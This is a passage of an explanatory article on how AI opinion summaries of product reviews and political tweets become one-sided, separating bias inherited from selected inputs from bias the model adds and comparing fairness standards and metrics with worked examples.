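# One-sided AI summaries of political tweets and product reviews: what comes from the input and what the model adds

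## What opinion summarisers do and how a summary becomes one-sided

Opinion summarisation condenses many opinionated texts, such as tweets or product reviews, into one short text. A shopper can read four sentences instead of four hundred reviews, and the manufacturer can use the same summary to learn what annoys its customers. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) describe both uses in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* and apply language models to Amazon product reviews, Tripadvisor hotel reviews and political posts on X, formerly Twitter.

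The texts being summarised often disagree. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that critics openly contradicted one another on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the performances, for about 40% of the films in a collection of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. A short summary has to leave out some of what the critics wrote, and what it omits may come mostly from one side. This can happen because the texts already leaned one way or because the model added a lean, and readers can't tell which from the summary alone.

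### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summariser copies sentences, or whole tweets, from the input. LexRank, a well-known example, compares every text with every other, gives the highest scores to texts that resemble many other high-scoring texts, and copies the top few. Sentences copied from different authors tend to repeat each other and jump from topic to topic. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, which can merge what several people wrote. Language models normally summarise this way.

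The balance of a summary is easy to check when it consists of copied tweets, because each tweet has one author and one label, so a researcher only has to count. Rewritten summaries are harder to check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, point out that a summary can contain words that appear nowhere in the input, and that a word like "good" may come from both groups if both used it. A single sentence can also carry two opposed opinions, such as "Supporters praise the candidate's trade policy, while critics call the candidate unfit." Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, therefore had ChatGPT split each summary sentence into statements with one opinion each, and then had a trained classifier label every statement as left or right. These statements can be counted, but the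 result depends on how the sentences were split and how the classifier labelled them.

### Twenty tweets and four statements

Suppose a summariser receives 20 tweets about an election, 15 left-leaning and 5 right-leaning. The input mix is 75% left and 25% right. The left holds the majority opinion and the right the minority opinion, judged by the number of tweets in this input. The summary splits into four statements, each expressing a single opinion.

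A summary with three left statements and one right statement would match the input. Two of each would make opinion look evenly split, four left statements would omit the minority, and one left statement with three from the right would make the minority look like the majority. With only four statements, each one accounts for 25 percentage points, so a single skewed summary may be due to chance. Researchers therefore average over hundreds of inputs.

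Even a reliable average over inputs like this one doesn't show why the summaries are one-sided. A model that writes 4 to 0 may exaggerate whichever side is larger, or it may have a side preference for the left, meaning that it gives the left too much room whether the left is the majority or the minority. Giving the same model 5 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning tweets can help distinguish these explanations.

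| What the model does | Statements (left–right) from 15 left, 5 right | Statements (left–right) from 5 left, 15 right | Response to the mix | Average left share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the input | 3–1 | 1–3 | 1 | 50% |
| Flattens | 2–2 | 2–2 | 0 | 50% |
| Exaggerates the majority | 4–0 | 0–4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prefers the left | 4–0 | 2–2 | 1 | 75% |
| Prefers the right | 2–2 | 0–4 | 1 | 25% |
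| Strongly prefers the right | 1–3 | 0–4 | 0.5 | 12.5% |

The response to the mix is the change in the left's share of the summary divided by the change in its share of the input. The swap lowers the left's share of the input by 50 points, from 75% to 25%. An exaggerating model lowers the left's share of the summary by 100 points, from 100% to 0%, which gives a response of 2. If a model always adds one left statement to the proportional summary, the left's share also falls by 50 points, which gives the correct response of 1, but the share is too high both before and after the swap. The last column shows this error, because a model without a side preference gives the left an average share of 50% over two mirrored inputs. In the bottom row, the response falls to 0.5 only because the left's share cannot drop below zero, so a strong preference can look like partial flattening when judged by the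 response alone.

The 2 to 2 summary is as ambiguous as the 4 to 0 one, because on the first input, flattening and a mild preference for the right produce identical text. The same ambiguity can affect claims about majorities in this field. Marozzo and Iannicelli, for example, write that models tend to overweight majority views when nobody controls the input mix. Only a test that changes which side is the majority can establish this.

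### Inherited and model-created bias

Inherited bias is one-sidedness that is already in the input and that a faithful summary passes on. If the 20 tweets come from an evenly split public, a 3 to 1 summary reports the tweets correctly but misleads anyone who takes it for a report on the public. The input may become one-sided only shortly before the model reads it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) describes systems in which a search step picks texts for the model and leaves out whole perspectives.

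Model-created bias is the difference between the summary's opinion mix and the mix that the chosen fairness standard requires for that input. If the standard requires the summary to match the input, the 2 to 2 summary of the 15 left and 5 right tweets gives the left 25 percentage points too little. If the standard requires equal space for both sides, that summary has no bias, and the 3 to 1 summary gives the left 25 points too much. Readers therefore need to know which standard was used to interpret a bias figure.

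The two biases can also cancel out. If the public is evenly split but 75% of the input leans left, a model that evens out the two sides will write a summary with two left-leaning and two right-leaning statements. This summary matches public opinion even though the model ignored the proportions in its input, so checking summaries against opinion polls would miss the failure.

Researchers control the input to isolate what the model adds. While studying gender, Steen and Markert (2023) found in *Bias in News Summarization* that biases in the news articles confounded their analysis of the summaries, so they generated articles whose demographic attributes they controlled. For opinions, the simplest control is a balanced input, because a summary that matches it also gives each side equal room. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tests this with equal numbers of left, centre and right news articles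 in random order, so a neutral summary would be about one third each. Two versions of Google's Gemma-3, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, produced 62.5% and 65.6% right-leaning content, while the smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 produced between 44% and 54% left-leaning content. Faulty labelling of the summaries could shift all these figures in one direction, but it could not easily push two model families in opposite directions, so at least part of the gap between them must come from the models.

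A balanced input reveals whether a model favours one side, but not whether it understates or exaggerates a majority, because the input has no majority.

### Three standards of fairness

The proportional standard requires each side's share of the summary to match its share of the input. Huang and colleagues apply it strictly to political tweets. If the input is 70% left and 30% right, they count an evenly split summary as unfair. The standard suits a voter who wants to gauge opinion, because such a reader will take the space each side gets as a hint about its size, and any other split would mislead them.

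*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) borrows a looser version from American employment law, under which a group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose an extractive program copies four of the 20 tweets, of which 15 lean left and five lean right. If it copies three left-leaning tweets and one right-leaning tweet, it selects 20% of each side. If it copies two of each, it selects 13% of the left-leaning tweets and 40% of the right-leaning ones. The left's rate is then a third of the right's, far below the 80% threshold, so the majority suffers adverse impact. Zhang and colleagues suggest a tolerance about this strict for party politics and a more relaxed one for product reviews.

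The equal standard gives each side the same room whatever its size. It is most useful to a buyer looking for rare defects. Suppose that 18 of 20 reviews praise a kettle and two report that the handle comes off when the kettle is full. In a summary of four statements, the proportional share of the complaints is 0.4 of a statement, which in practice often means none. Under the equal standard the complaints get two statements, but a careless reader may then conclude that half of all kettles have this defect. Giving the sides equal room also conflicts with treating every review equally, because each of the two unhappy customers gets nine times as much room as each happy one.

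Both of these standards measure how much of a summary belongs to each side, so they can miss things a reader would notice. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, summarised four reviews of a chair, two positive and two negative. The summary has two favourable sentences, about price and usefulness to caregivers, and two unfavourable ones, about a strong smell and doubtful quality. Zhang and colleagues still judge it unfair because it leaves out several of the critics' specific points, including that the red chair was closer to neon orange and that the footrest was unstable.

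The coverage standard addresses this by giving each input text the same chance of being reflected. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue for this standard in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, using a set of reviews in which the 67% that are positive mostly repeat two points, while the 33% that are negative spread over four. For example, a hotel might have 12 reviews, of which four praise the view, four praise the breakfast, and four each make a different complaint, about the noise, the lift, the carpet or the bill. A proportional summary of six statements needs four positive ones, so it has to repeat itself about the view and the breakfast and has space for only two of the four complaints. A summary that makes each of the six points once reflects every review exactly once and so meets the coverage standard, but it contains two positive statements and four negative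 ones, the reverse of the ratio in the reviews.

This suits a reader who wants every distinct point. Whether it misleads about numbers depends on the wording. A bare list of six points doesn't show how many people made each one. Li and colleagues note that language models can write "most" or "a few", and a summary with such words can name a point once and still tell the reader roughly how many people made it.

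In *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023) ask whether a summary contains each distinct opinion in the input, regardless of how many people hold it. They call a summary biased if it concentrates on some opinions at the expense of others. On this view, a summary of a hundred tweets should include a dissenting opinion even if only one tweet expresses it.

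No general argument settles which standard is right. Dash and colleagues decline to recommend one and build programs that can follow several, while Zhang and colleagues let users set any target mix. Readers don't apply a single rule either. Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) found in *Fairness for Whom?* that people's judgements of fairness changed with the topic of the tweets.

### Where the question and the test data came from

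Most early review summarisers were not designed to represent every side. Most early systems copied parts of reviews because there were few finished summaries to learn from, according to *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization with Content Planning* (2020). In *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization as Copycat-Review Generation*, Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2019) found a way to generate new text without such examples. Their model, Copycat, learned to produce a review of a product from other reviews of the same product. To get a summary, they minimised the novelty of the output so that it resembled an average review. They wanted summaries to give the dominant opinions, arguing that a consensus helps people decide quickly, so leaving out a lone complaint was consistent with their aim.

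The question of fairness came from work on tweets. Shandilya, Ghosh and Ghosh (2018) raised it first in the two-page paper *Fairness of Extractive Text Summarization*. Dash and colleagues followed with a larger study of whether extractive summaries represent social groups fairly. They ran eight extractive programs on three sets of tweets and had each program pick 50. They had first compared the quality of each group's tweets, by counting informative words and measuring overlap with human-made summaries, and found the groups about equal.

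One of the three sets concerned the 2016 US presidential election, and 62% of its tweets favoured the Republican side. Four of the eight programs raised that share to between 64% and 68%, and the other four lowered it to between 48% and 56%. All eight summarised the same tweets, so the 20-point spread came from the programs. The same program could also shrink one majority and enlarge another. LSA, an algorithm that ranks tweets by their shared vocabulary, cut the Republican share from 62% to 48%, but in tweets about the allergy drug Claritin it raised the share written by women from 62% to 70%. Dash and colleagues did not swap the majority within a topic, so it is unclear from their figures whether a program favoured a particular side or tended to enlarge or shrink whichever majority it was given.

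Many later studies use the same election tweets. Darwish, Magdy and Zanouda collected them for *Trump vs. Hillary* (2017), taking the 50 most retweeted tweets of each day from 1 September to 8 November 2016, 3,450 in all. One annotator marked each tweet as supporting or attacking Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, or as neutral. A second person checked 50 of the labels and fully agreed with 90% of them. Dash and colleagues removed duplicates, leaving 2,120 tweets, and merged the labels into three groups: 1,309 tweets for Trump or against Clinton, 658 for Clinton or against Trump, and 153 neutral. Later authors call the first group right-leaning and the second left-leaning, and usually leave out the neutral tweets.

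These labels don't reliably show a writer's political leaning, since a socialist's attack on Clinton counts as right-leaning. About 40% of the original 3,450 tweets came from the two candidates' own accounts, so much of the material is campaign messaging from one autumn rather than a sample of what voters thought. It includes slogans and hashtags that a model may recognise.

Most tests on reviews use Amazon reviews. Zhang and colleagues used sets of eight reviews with star ratings from one to five, and Li and colleagues used sets of eight that they sorted into negative, neutral and positive. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025), a study of prompts, took eight reviews of the same product from a newer collection, Amazon Reviews 2023, and kept only reviews of 30 to 120 words. *Less Is More?* (2025), in which the same researchers removed parts of models to make them smaller, used that collection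 and the election tweets again. Results on "Amazon reviews" from different papers may therefore rest on different reviews and labels.

*REFER* uses political tweets and product reviews to build a test, with 900 inputs from each source. Each input contains 30 tweets or eight reviews. A third of the inputs are balanced, a third have 75% from one side, and a third reverse that majority, with 75% from the other side.

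## How the input becomes lopsided before a model reads it

In a test like *REFER*, researchers decide how many texts represent each side. On a shopping site or social network, the balance depends on who writes and which texts a program passes to the model.

Suppose 1,000 people buy a toaster, and 700 of them are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied buyers and 15% of the other 300 write a review, the shop receives 35 positive and 45 negative reviews. A summary that meets the proportional standard will report a mostly negative reception, although 70% of buyers are satisfied.

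According to Karaman (2021), *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, a group's share of the reviews equals its share of the customers times its chance of posting, divided by the average chance of posting. In the toaster example, 80 of 1,000 buyers write reviews, so the average chance is 8%. The satisfied buyers' share falls from 70% to 70% × 5/8, or 44%, and the dissatisfied buyers' share rises from 30% to 30% × 15/8, or 56%. A low rate of reviewing does not skew the mix by itself. If 1% of each group wrote reviews, the expected mix would still be 70 to 30.

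### Who writes reviews

Measuring this distortion requires knowing what people who wrote nothing thought. Karaman had this information for a large hotel group, which surveyed its guests privately after their stay and also hosted public reviews on its own website. The data cover 389,789 surveys from January 2014 to May 2015. The group invited a random quarter of the respondents to post a review. The rest could still post one by going to the website on their own.

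Among guests who weren't prompted to write a review, those who privately rated their stay 4 out of 10 or lower made up 5% of the people surveyed but 10% of the reviewers. Karaman's estimates imply that an unprompted guest had a 1.5% chance of writing a review after a stay rated 1 out of 10, about 0.6% after a 10, and only 0.2% after a lukewarm 7. The unhappiest guests were therefore between two and three times as likely to write as the happiest, close to the threefold difference in the toaster example. Satisfied guests were still the majority of reviewers, though, because so few guests were unhappy to begin with.

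Prompting guests to write reviews raised everyone's participation, especially that of guests with moderate experiences. Karaman found that the private ratings of prompted reviewers were closer to those of everyone surveyed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 0.016 for prompted reviewers and 0.078 for unprompted ones. A hotel can therefore change what a summariser reads by starting to ask for reviews, even if its rooms stay the same. If it asks only the guests it expects to be pleased, it can tilt the reviews in its own favour.

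Some unhappy guests also gave higher ratings in public than in private. Unprompted reviewers saw the average of earlier ratings while they wrote, and their own ratings tended to move towards it. Among unprompted reviewers who had privately given 2 out of 10, 40% posted more than the equivalent one star, compared with 4% of prompted reviewers. On average, public ratings were higher than private ones in both groups. However, the private ratings are an imperfect comparison because only about 2% of guests answered the survey and Karaman could follow only members of the loyalty programme.

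On many sites, satisfied customers are the most eager to write reviews. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2019), in *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that many platforms had mostly top ratings, some at the bottom and few in the middle. They attribute this partly to people with extreme experiences choosing to review. According to Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, people with favourable opinions were much more likely to post than people with negative or moderate ones. If we swap the two reviewing rates in the toaster example, the shop gets 105 positive and 15 negative reviews, and a proportional summary will make the toaster look better than its buyers think it is. The bias a summary inherits from reviews can therefore run towards either praise or complaint.

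Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, give the star ratings on 33 platforms, from almost 400 million reviews. The weekday figures for five of them show how different the raw material can be:

| Platform | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | 1 star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot (companies) | 76.4% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Amazon (products) | 63.8% | 16.1% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
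| Yelp (local businesses) | 46.4% | 20.9% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 15.2% |
| Goodreads (books) | 35.6% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Skytrax (air travel) | 22.8% | 16.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 40.6% |

On Amazon, about 80% of ratings are four or five stars and 12% are one or two, while on Skytrax more than half are one or two. We can't tell from these figures how much of this skew comes from self-selection, because air travel may annoy people more than books do. Buyers also tend to choose things they expect to like, which raises ratings without misrepresenting buyers' opinions but misleads shoppers with different tastes.

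### Who writes political posts

Political posting is even more concentrated. Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* matched the survey answers of 3,518 American adults to their public accounts. Between November 2019 and September 2020, the most active tenth of users wrote 92% of the tweets, so a random sample of 20 tweets from that period would include about 18 of theirs. Of this tenth, 69% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 26% were Republicans or leaned Republican.

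*Politics on Twitter* (Bestvater, Shah and colleagues, 2022) analyzed nearly a million tweets that 942 American adults posted between May 2020 and May 2021. A quarter of users wrote 99% of the political tweets, while the typical user posted three political tweets. People aged 50 and over were 24% of users and wrote 78% of political tweets. Democrats wrote at least 70%. The typical Democrat and the typical Republican devoted similar shares of their tweets to politics, so the party gap arose because there were more Democrats on the site.

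These figures are now out of date on partisan balance. Törnberg (2026) found that the balance among people who post on Twitter, now X, swung by over 70 percentage points from Democrats to Republicans between 2020 and 2024. An earlier version, *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025), put the swing at about 50 points. Törnberg used the American National Election Studies, a national survey held around presidential elections, and weighted each user by how often they reported posting about politics. Someone who posted several times a day counted ten times as much as someone in the least frequent category of posters. Because the posting rates are self-reported and the weights are rough, the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

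In the 2025 version, Democrats led by about 45 points among posts in 2020, and Republicans led modestly in 2024. Democrats still slightly outnumbered Republicans among the site's users in 2024, but many of those Democrats had stopped posting while continuing to read. A faithful summary of posts from that year could therefore report a Republican majority on a site where most partisan users voted Democratic.

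Most X users post nothing for a model to summarise. A Pew Research Center survey conducted after Twitter became X found that 65% of users don't post at all and 14% post at least some political content. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to post only or mostly about politics (9% versus 5%). Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes the same pattern in wider research, with a tiny minority producing most political content while the majority only views it.

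The people who do post are also unusually partisan. Törnberg measured how much more warmly each respondent felt towards one party than the other, and found that political posting rose with the size of that gap. Selecting equal numbers of tweets from each side doesn't correct for this. If an input has ten tweets from each side but the keenest partisans wrote all 20, a faithful summary will describe a public more divided than the real one.

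### Which texts reach the model

A popular product may have more reviews than a company wants to pay a model to read, and an election produces far more tweets than any model can read at once, so a program has to choose which ones to include. Its rules can shift the mix of opinions again, and a reader who sees only the published posts and the finished summary may easily attribute that shift to the model.

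People who collect tweets have to decide whether to keep retweets. Bestvater and colleagues classed 44% of retweets as political but only 8% of original tweets, so a collection without retweets leaves out much of what people share about politics. If one side relies more on retweets than the other, removing them also changes the balance between the sides. Keeping every retweet as a separate text can count one popular slogan hundreds of times. Ranking tweets by engagement favours famous accounts, such as those of the two candidates in the 2016 election tweets.

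Which days the reviews come from can also matter. Bayerl and colleagues found that weekend reviews are on average 0.04 stars lower than weekday reviews, mainly because different people write them. On Amazon the difference is 0.01 stars, too small to affect a summary. On kununu, a German site where employees review their employers, five-star reviews fall from 36.7% of all reviews on weekdays to 29.5% at weekends, while one-star reviews rise from 8.6% to 13.3%. A program that reads only the newest few reviews could describe an employer noticeably more harshly on a Monday morning than on a Friday.

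Filtering out fake reviews is another form of selection, but not filtering them is also risky. Fortune (2023) cited reports estimating that 15% to 40% of Amazon reviews are fake. Paid praise that gets past a filter becomes part of the majority opinion that a faithful model reports. An overly strict filter may remove honest reviews, and if most of those are on one side, the input will shift toward the other.

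Length limits can have the largest effect. In the toaster example, the 35 positive reviews might have 40 words each and the 45 negative ones 120, because complaints take longer to explain. If the model's input is limited to 2,000 words, a program that adds the shortest reviews first includes all 35 positive reviews and 5 negative ones, so the input is 88% positive. A program that adds the longest first and stops when the next one doesn't fit includes 16 negative reviews and no positive ones. Ranking by "helpful" votes could produce either result, or anything in between, depending on how shoppers voted.

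Now suppose the program uses the shortest reviews and the model writes eight statements, six of them positive.

| Stage | Positive share | Change from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 buyers | 70% | |
| 80 published reviews | 44% | −26 points |
| 40 reviews passed to the model | 88% | +44 points |
| 8 statements in the summary | 75% | −13 points |

The model gave praise about 13 points less space than its share of the input. Yet the summary is 31 points more positive than the published reviews, so an outsider who compares the two may wrongly conclude that the model is biased toward praise. The summary also comes within five points of what buyers think, but only because three errors happen to offset one another.

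### Amazon's review highlights

Amazon introduced its AI-generated "review highlights" in August 2023, at first for some American shoppers on mobile phones. The feature is a short paragraph on the product page about the product features and customer sentiment that customers frequently mention in written reviews. On a later page, Amazon calls it a summary of common themes. Under either description, how often customers mention a complaint can determine whether it is included, but not how much of the paragraph it should fill.

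Amazon's summaries use only written reviews from verified purchases. Since 2019, customers have been able to leave a star rating without any text, so the average rating beside a summary can include thousands of people who wrote nothing for the model to summarize. If annoyed customers are more likely to explain their ratings, the written reviews will be more negative than the average rating. Amazon did not say in its announcement how many reviews the model reads for each product or how those reviews are chosen.

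An early summary for an air purifier, quoted by Digital Trends, shows the usual form. It praises the machine's quietness, looks, odor removal and effect on air quality, then ends with a sentence about "mixed opinions" on whether it helps with allergies and asthma.

Later in 2023 Bloomberg reporters went through dozens of the summaries and spoke to worried merchants. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) carries their report, which gives counts for four products:

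| Product and complaint | Customer ratings | Reviews with the complaint | Share of ratings | Summary mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game, hard to use | over 500 | 4 | under 1% | Yes |
| Tennis balls, smell | over 4,300 | 7 | under 0.2% | Yes |
| Mason jars, rusting lids | over 3,000 | 16 | about 0.5% | Yes |
| Backpack, cheap straps | 21,315 | over 900 | over 4% | No |

The sentence about the board game's ease of use filled about a third of its summary. Merchants had reason to dislike this, and one consultant described a client with 1,400 four- and five-star ratings whose summary warned that some customers found the item to be of poor quality, although critical feedback came to less than 2% of ratings. Amazon replied that it had heard very few concerns, that the highlights were increasing sales and that it would keep improving them. (How summaries affect buyers is a separate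 question.)

The headlines were about exaggerated complaints, but the backpack summary, which left a complaint out, is more informative. Relative to the number of ratings, that complaint was over 20 times as common as the one about the tennis balls. A general preference for negative reviews would explain the first three rows but not the fourth, and no single cut-off based on the share of ratings could produce all four.

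The percentages in the table understate how much of the text the model read made each point, because they include ratings without text. If only a tenth of the people who rated the tennis balls wrote anything, seven complaints would be 1.6% of the written reviews, which is still very little for a point that appeared in a short summary. The same correction makes the backpack omission harder to justify, because the omitted point would be a larger share of the written reviews than the table shows.

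A summary organised by topic can also be fair to each topic but misleading about the product. Perhaps nine reviewers of the board game mentioned ease of use, and four of them were critical. "Mixed opinions" would then describe those nine accurately but ignore the other reviewers, who had no trouble worth mentioning. In Value Added Resource's *Amazon AI Reviews Promised Better Buyer Experience, Sellers Say It Hurts Business*, the seller of a cosmetic bag rated 4.7 out of 5 makes a more extreme complaint, that Amazon marked its "fabric" as 100% negative. Nobody has verified the seller's account, but such a label could have an innocent explanation, since people who like a bag tend to praise the bag as a whole, and the word "fabric" may come up mainly when something is wrong with it.

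### What outsiders can work out

Bloomberg's counts are good evidence that some finished summaries misrepresented the published reviews. They are much weaker evidence about the model, because nobody outside Amazon knew which reviews it had received. They also can't show how common the problem was, since dozens of summaries chosen by reporters are not a random sample of Amazon's products. They cover only the feature's first months.

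Some explanations can still be tested from outside. If 4% of the backpack's reviews complained about the straps and the model read a random sample of 100 reviews, the chance that the sample contained no such complaint would be only about 1 in 60. Bad luck in a random sample therefore probably doesn't explain the omission. A ranking that favoured short or enthusiastic reviews still could, and so could a model that read dozens of complaints about straps and left them out of its summary.

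The repeated wording may also be a sign of flattening. The summaries of the air purifier, the board game and the jars all end with a sentence that begins "However, some". If a system adds one such sentence whenever it finds a complaint, critics get about the same space whether they are 1% of reviewers or 30%. Three examples aren't enough to show that this is happening. An auditor could check by collecting several hundred summaries of products with very different ratings and seeing whether the space for complaints grows as ratings fall.

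A better audit would focus on products with perhaps a dozen written reviews. The model could read all of them, so ranking and length limits would hardly matter, and a consistent gap between reviews and summaries would be hard to attribute to anything but the model or a hidden filter. Even starting such an audit has become harder on X. Tech Policy Press reports that Twitter cut off researchers' access to its data in April 2023, which ended the best available study of political slant in the news users saw on the platform, and that nobody had since produced a comparable one.

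## How the opinion mix of a summary is measured

Researchers have to turn a summary's opinion mix into percentages before comparing it with the input. They do this by labelling each statement in the summary as belonging to one side, measuring how closely the summary's wording resembles each side's texts, or checking which input texts support each statement. These methods can give opposite results for the same summary.

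Suppose eight people review a kettle. Six dislike it, and all six list the same five faults: the lid leaks, the handle gets hot, the switch sticks, the cord is short and the kettle is noisy. The other two like it, and both say it boils quickly, looks good and cost little. A summary makes each of these eight points once. Six of the eight reviews (75%) are critical, but only five of the summary's eight statements (62.5%) are.

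### Labelling each statement

As described earlier, Huang and colleagues used ChatGPT and a classifier to label each statement in a summary left or right. From these labels they calculated second-order SPD, short for statistical parity difference:

SPD = [(left share of input − right share of input) − (left share of summary − right share of summary)] ÷ 2

The left and right shares of a text add up to 1, so the score is the left's share of the input minus its share of the summary. A score below zero means the summary overrepresents the left. With "critical" in place of "left", the kettle summary scores 0.75 − 0.625 = +0.125, so criticism's share of the summary is 12.5 percentage points too low.

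The scale runs from −1 to 1, but the possible scores for any single input cover only part of it. If 25% of the tweets lean left, the score can range from −0.75 to +0.25, and a summary with no left-leaning statements would get +0.25.

Huang and colleagues wanted a signed score because common measures of the distance between two distributions don't show which side gained. One of these is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of opinion that has moved by how far it has moved. *When Bigger Isn't Better* gives the example of a set of news articles split evenly between left, centre and right, whose summary is 11% left, 33% centre and 56% right. About 22 percentage points have moved two steps, from left to right, which gives a distance of 0.45. A summary that leaned equally far left would have the same distance.

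The way a summary is split into statements can change the result. In an example that Li and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 for a similar task, a clause about Mike Pence winning a debate "with his calm demeanor and strong debating skills" becomes three statements: that Pence won, that he won with a calm demeanour, and that he won with strong debating skills. If a summary gives each side one sentence, but one side's sentence splits into three statements like this and the other's contains only one, the measured ratio is 3 to 1.

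Counting statements also ignores most of the words a summary uses to indicate how many people hold a view. Huang and colleagues made one exception, giving half weight to sentences containing "the minority". A summary with two left statements and one right statement containing "the minority" therefore counts as 80% left instead of 67%. A statement about what "most" people think still counts the same as one about what "some" people think.

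### Errors in the labels

Huang and colleagues' classifier labelled 91.6% of test tweets correctly. If it makes mistakes equally often on both sides, it will label 91.6% of the statements in an entirely left-leaning summary as left, and 8.4% of those in an entirely right-leaning one. In general:

measured left share = 0.084 + 0.832 × true left share

The measured difference between two summaries is therefore about 0.83 times the real difference. If a model matched its input perfectly, its measured response to the mix would be 0.83, so it would seem to flatten opinion slightly. For example, a summary that is truly 75% left would be measured as 70.8% left. The input would stay at 75% because a person labelled the tweets, so a perfect summary would get an SPD of +0.04.

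A researcher can correct for symmetric errors by reversing the formula. Asymmetric errors are worse because they can make a summary seem to favour one side when it doesn't. If a classifier recognised 97% of left statements but only 80% of right ones, an evenly split summary would appear to be 58.5% left.

The 91.6% figure also comes from tweets, which contain slogans and hashtags, while ChatGPT writes short, tidy statements. Huang and colleagues don't report testing the classifier on such statements. The classifier has no neutral category, so it must label even "The tweets discuss the election" as left or right. If it usually labeled such sentences left, every summary that contained them would appear to lean left.

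Tone labels have a similar weakness. *When Bigger Isn't Better* describes an article that quotes Rudy Giuliani attacking a decision to jail Paul Manafort. The summary reports Giuliani's criticism in calmer words, so a tone measure counts it as neutral even though it gives only his side.

### Comparing the wording with each side's texts

Zhang and colleagues avoid labelling statements. They put all of one side's texts together, compare the summary with them, and repeat this for the other side. They use three methods of comparison:

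- N-gram matching credits each word in the summary to every side that used it. Zhang and colleagues match single words, because in over 80% of their samples the summary shared no two- or three-word sequence with the input.
- BERTScore compares numerical representations of the text, so "cheap" can match "cost little".
- BARTScore uses a language model called BART to estimate how well the summary as a whole follows from one side's texts.

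BERTScore and BARTScore produce a similarity score for each side, which is not yet a share of the summary. Zhang and colleagues convert the scores with a function called softmax:

share of a side = exp(its score ÷ 0.1) ÷ the sum of the same term for all sides

The 0.1 is the "temperature", and it has a large effect on the shares. With two sides, a gap of only 0.05 between the scores gives shares of about 62% and 38%, and a gap of 0.11 gives 75% and 25%. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.11 would give 53% and 47%. If the two scores are almost equal, the summary is measured as close to evenly split.

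Zhang and colleagues then calculate several measures from the shares. If the kettle reviews are equally long and the matching recovers the true shares, the result is 62.5% critical and 37.5% favourable.

The Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) is the percentage of summaries in which any side's share is below 0.8 times its share of the input. The critics make up 75% of the input, so they need at least 60% of the summary, and they have 62.5%. The fans make up 25% of the input, so they need at least 20%, and they have 37.5%. The summary therefore counts as fair. Zhang and colleagues also average the BUR over all tolerances from 0 to 1, because some users would want a stricter or more lenient tolerance than 0.8.

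The Unfair Error Rate (UER) is the average shortfall:

UER = average over the sides of max(0, input share − summary share)

The critics fall short by 0.125 and the fans by nothing, so the UER is 0.0625, or 6.25%.

Second-Order Fairness (SOF) measures how unevenly the shortfall falls on the sides:

SOF = average over the sides of |shortfall − mean shortfall|

The mean shortfall is 0.0625, and each side is 0.0625 away from it, so the SOF is also 6.25%. With two sides, the SOF of a single summary always equals its UER, because only one side can fall short. But for GPT-3.5's summaries of tweets by men and women about the drug Claritin, Zhang and colleagues report a UER of 7.53% and an SOF of only 0.17%. They presumably averaged each group's shortfall over the whole collection before comparing the groups.

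Zhang and colleagues measure each group's share of the input by words, not by number of texts. If the two fans had each written 150 words about the kettle and the six critics 50 words each, the input would count as evenly split. A summary counts as unfair if even one group falls short, so the BUR tends to rise with the number of groups. This means a BUR for five groups of star ratings is not comparable with one for two parties.

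The matching method affects the results even more. For the same GPT-3.5 summaries of Yelp reviews, the BUR was 22% with n-grams, 34% with BERTScore and 60% with BARTScore. The methods can also rank models differently. On the Claritin tweets, the largest Llama 2 model had a lower UER than the smallest when measured with n-grams, but a higher one with BARTScore.

### Checking which texts support each statement

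Li and colleagues use an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. They first have GPT-3.5 split the summary into simple statements, and they remove repeats. They then use the entailment model to compare every input text with every statement. They split longer texts into chunks of up to 100 words and use the highest probability among the chunks.

coverage of a text = average, over all statements, of the probability that the text implies the statement

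Equal Coverage = average over the sides of |mean coverage of the side's texts − mean coverage of all texts|

A perfectly fair summary has an Equal Coverage score of 0. Each critical review of the kettle supports five of the eight statements, a coverage of 0.625, and each favourable review supports three, a coverage of 0.375. The mean over all eight reviews is (6 × 0.625 + 2 × 0.375) ÷ 8 = 0.5625. Coverage of the critical reviews is 0.0625 above this mean, and coverage of the favourable reviews is 0.1875 below it. Equal Coverage is the average of these two gaps, 0.125, with the critical reviews over-represented.

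| Score | Value for the kettle summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order SPD | +0.125 | Too little criticism |
| BUR | 0% | Fair |
| UER and SOF | 6.25% | Too little criticism |
| Equal Coverage | 0.125 | Too much criticism |

Researchers would correctly report that the model reduced the majority's share if they used SPD, and that it favoured the majority if they used Equal Coverage.

### Why repetition changes what counts as fair

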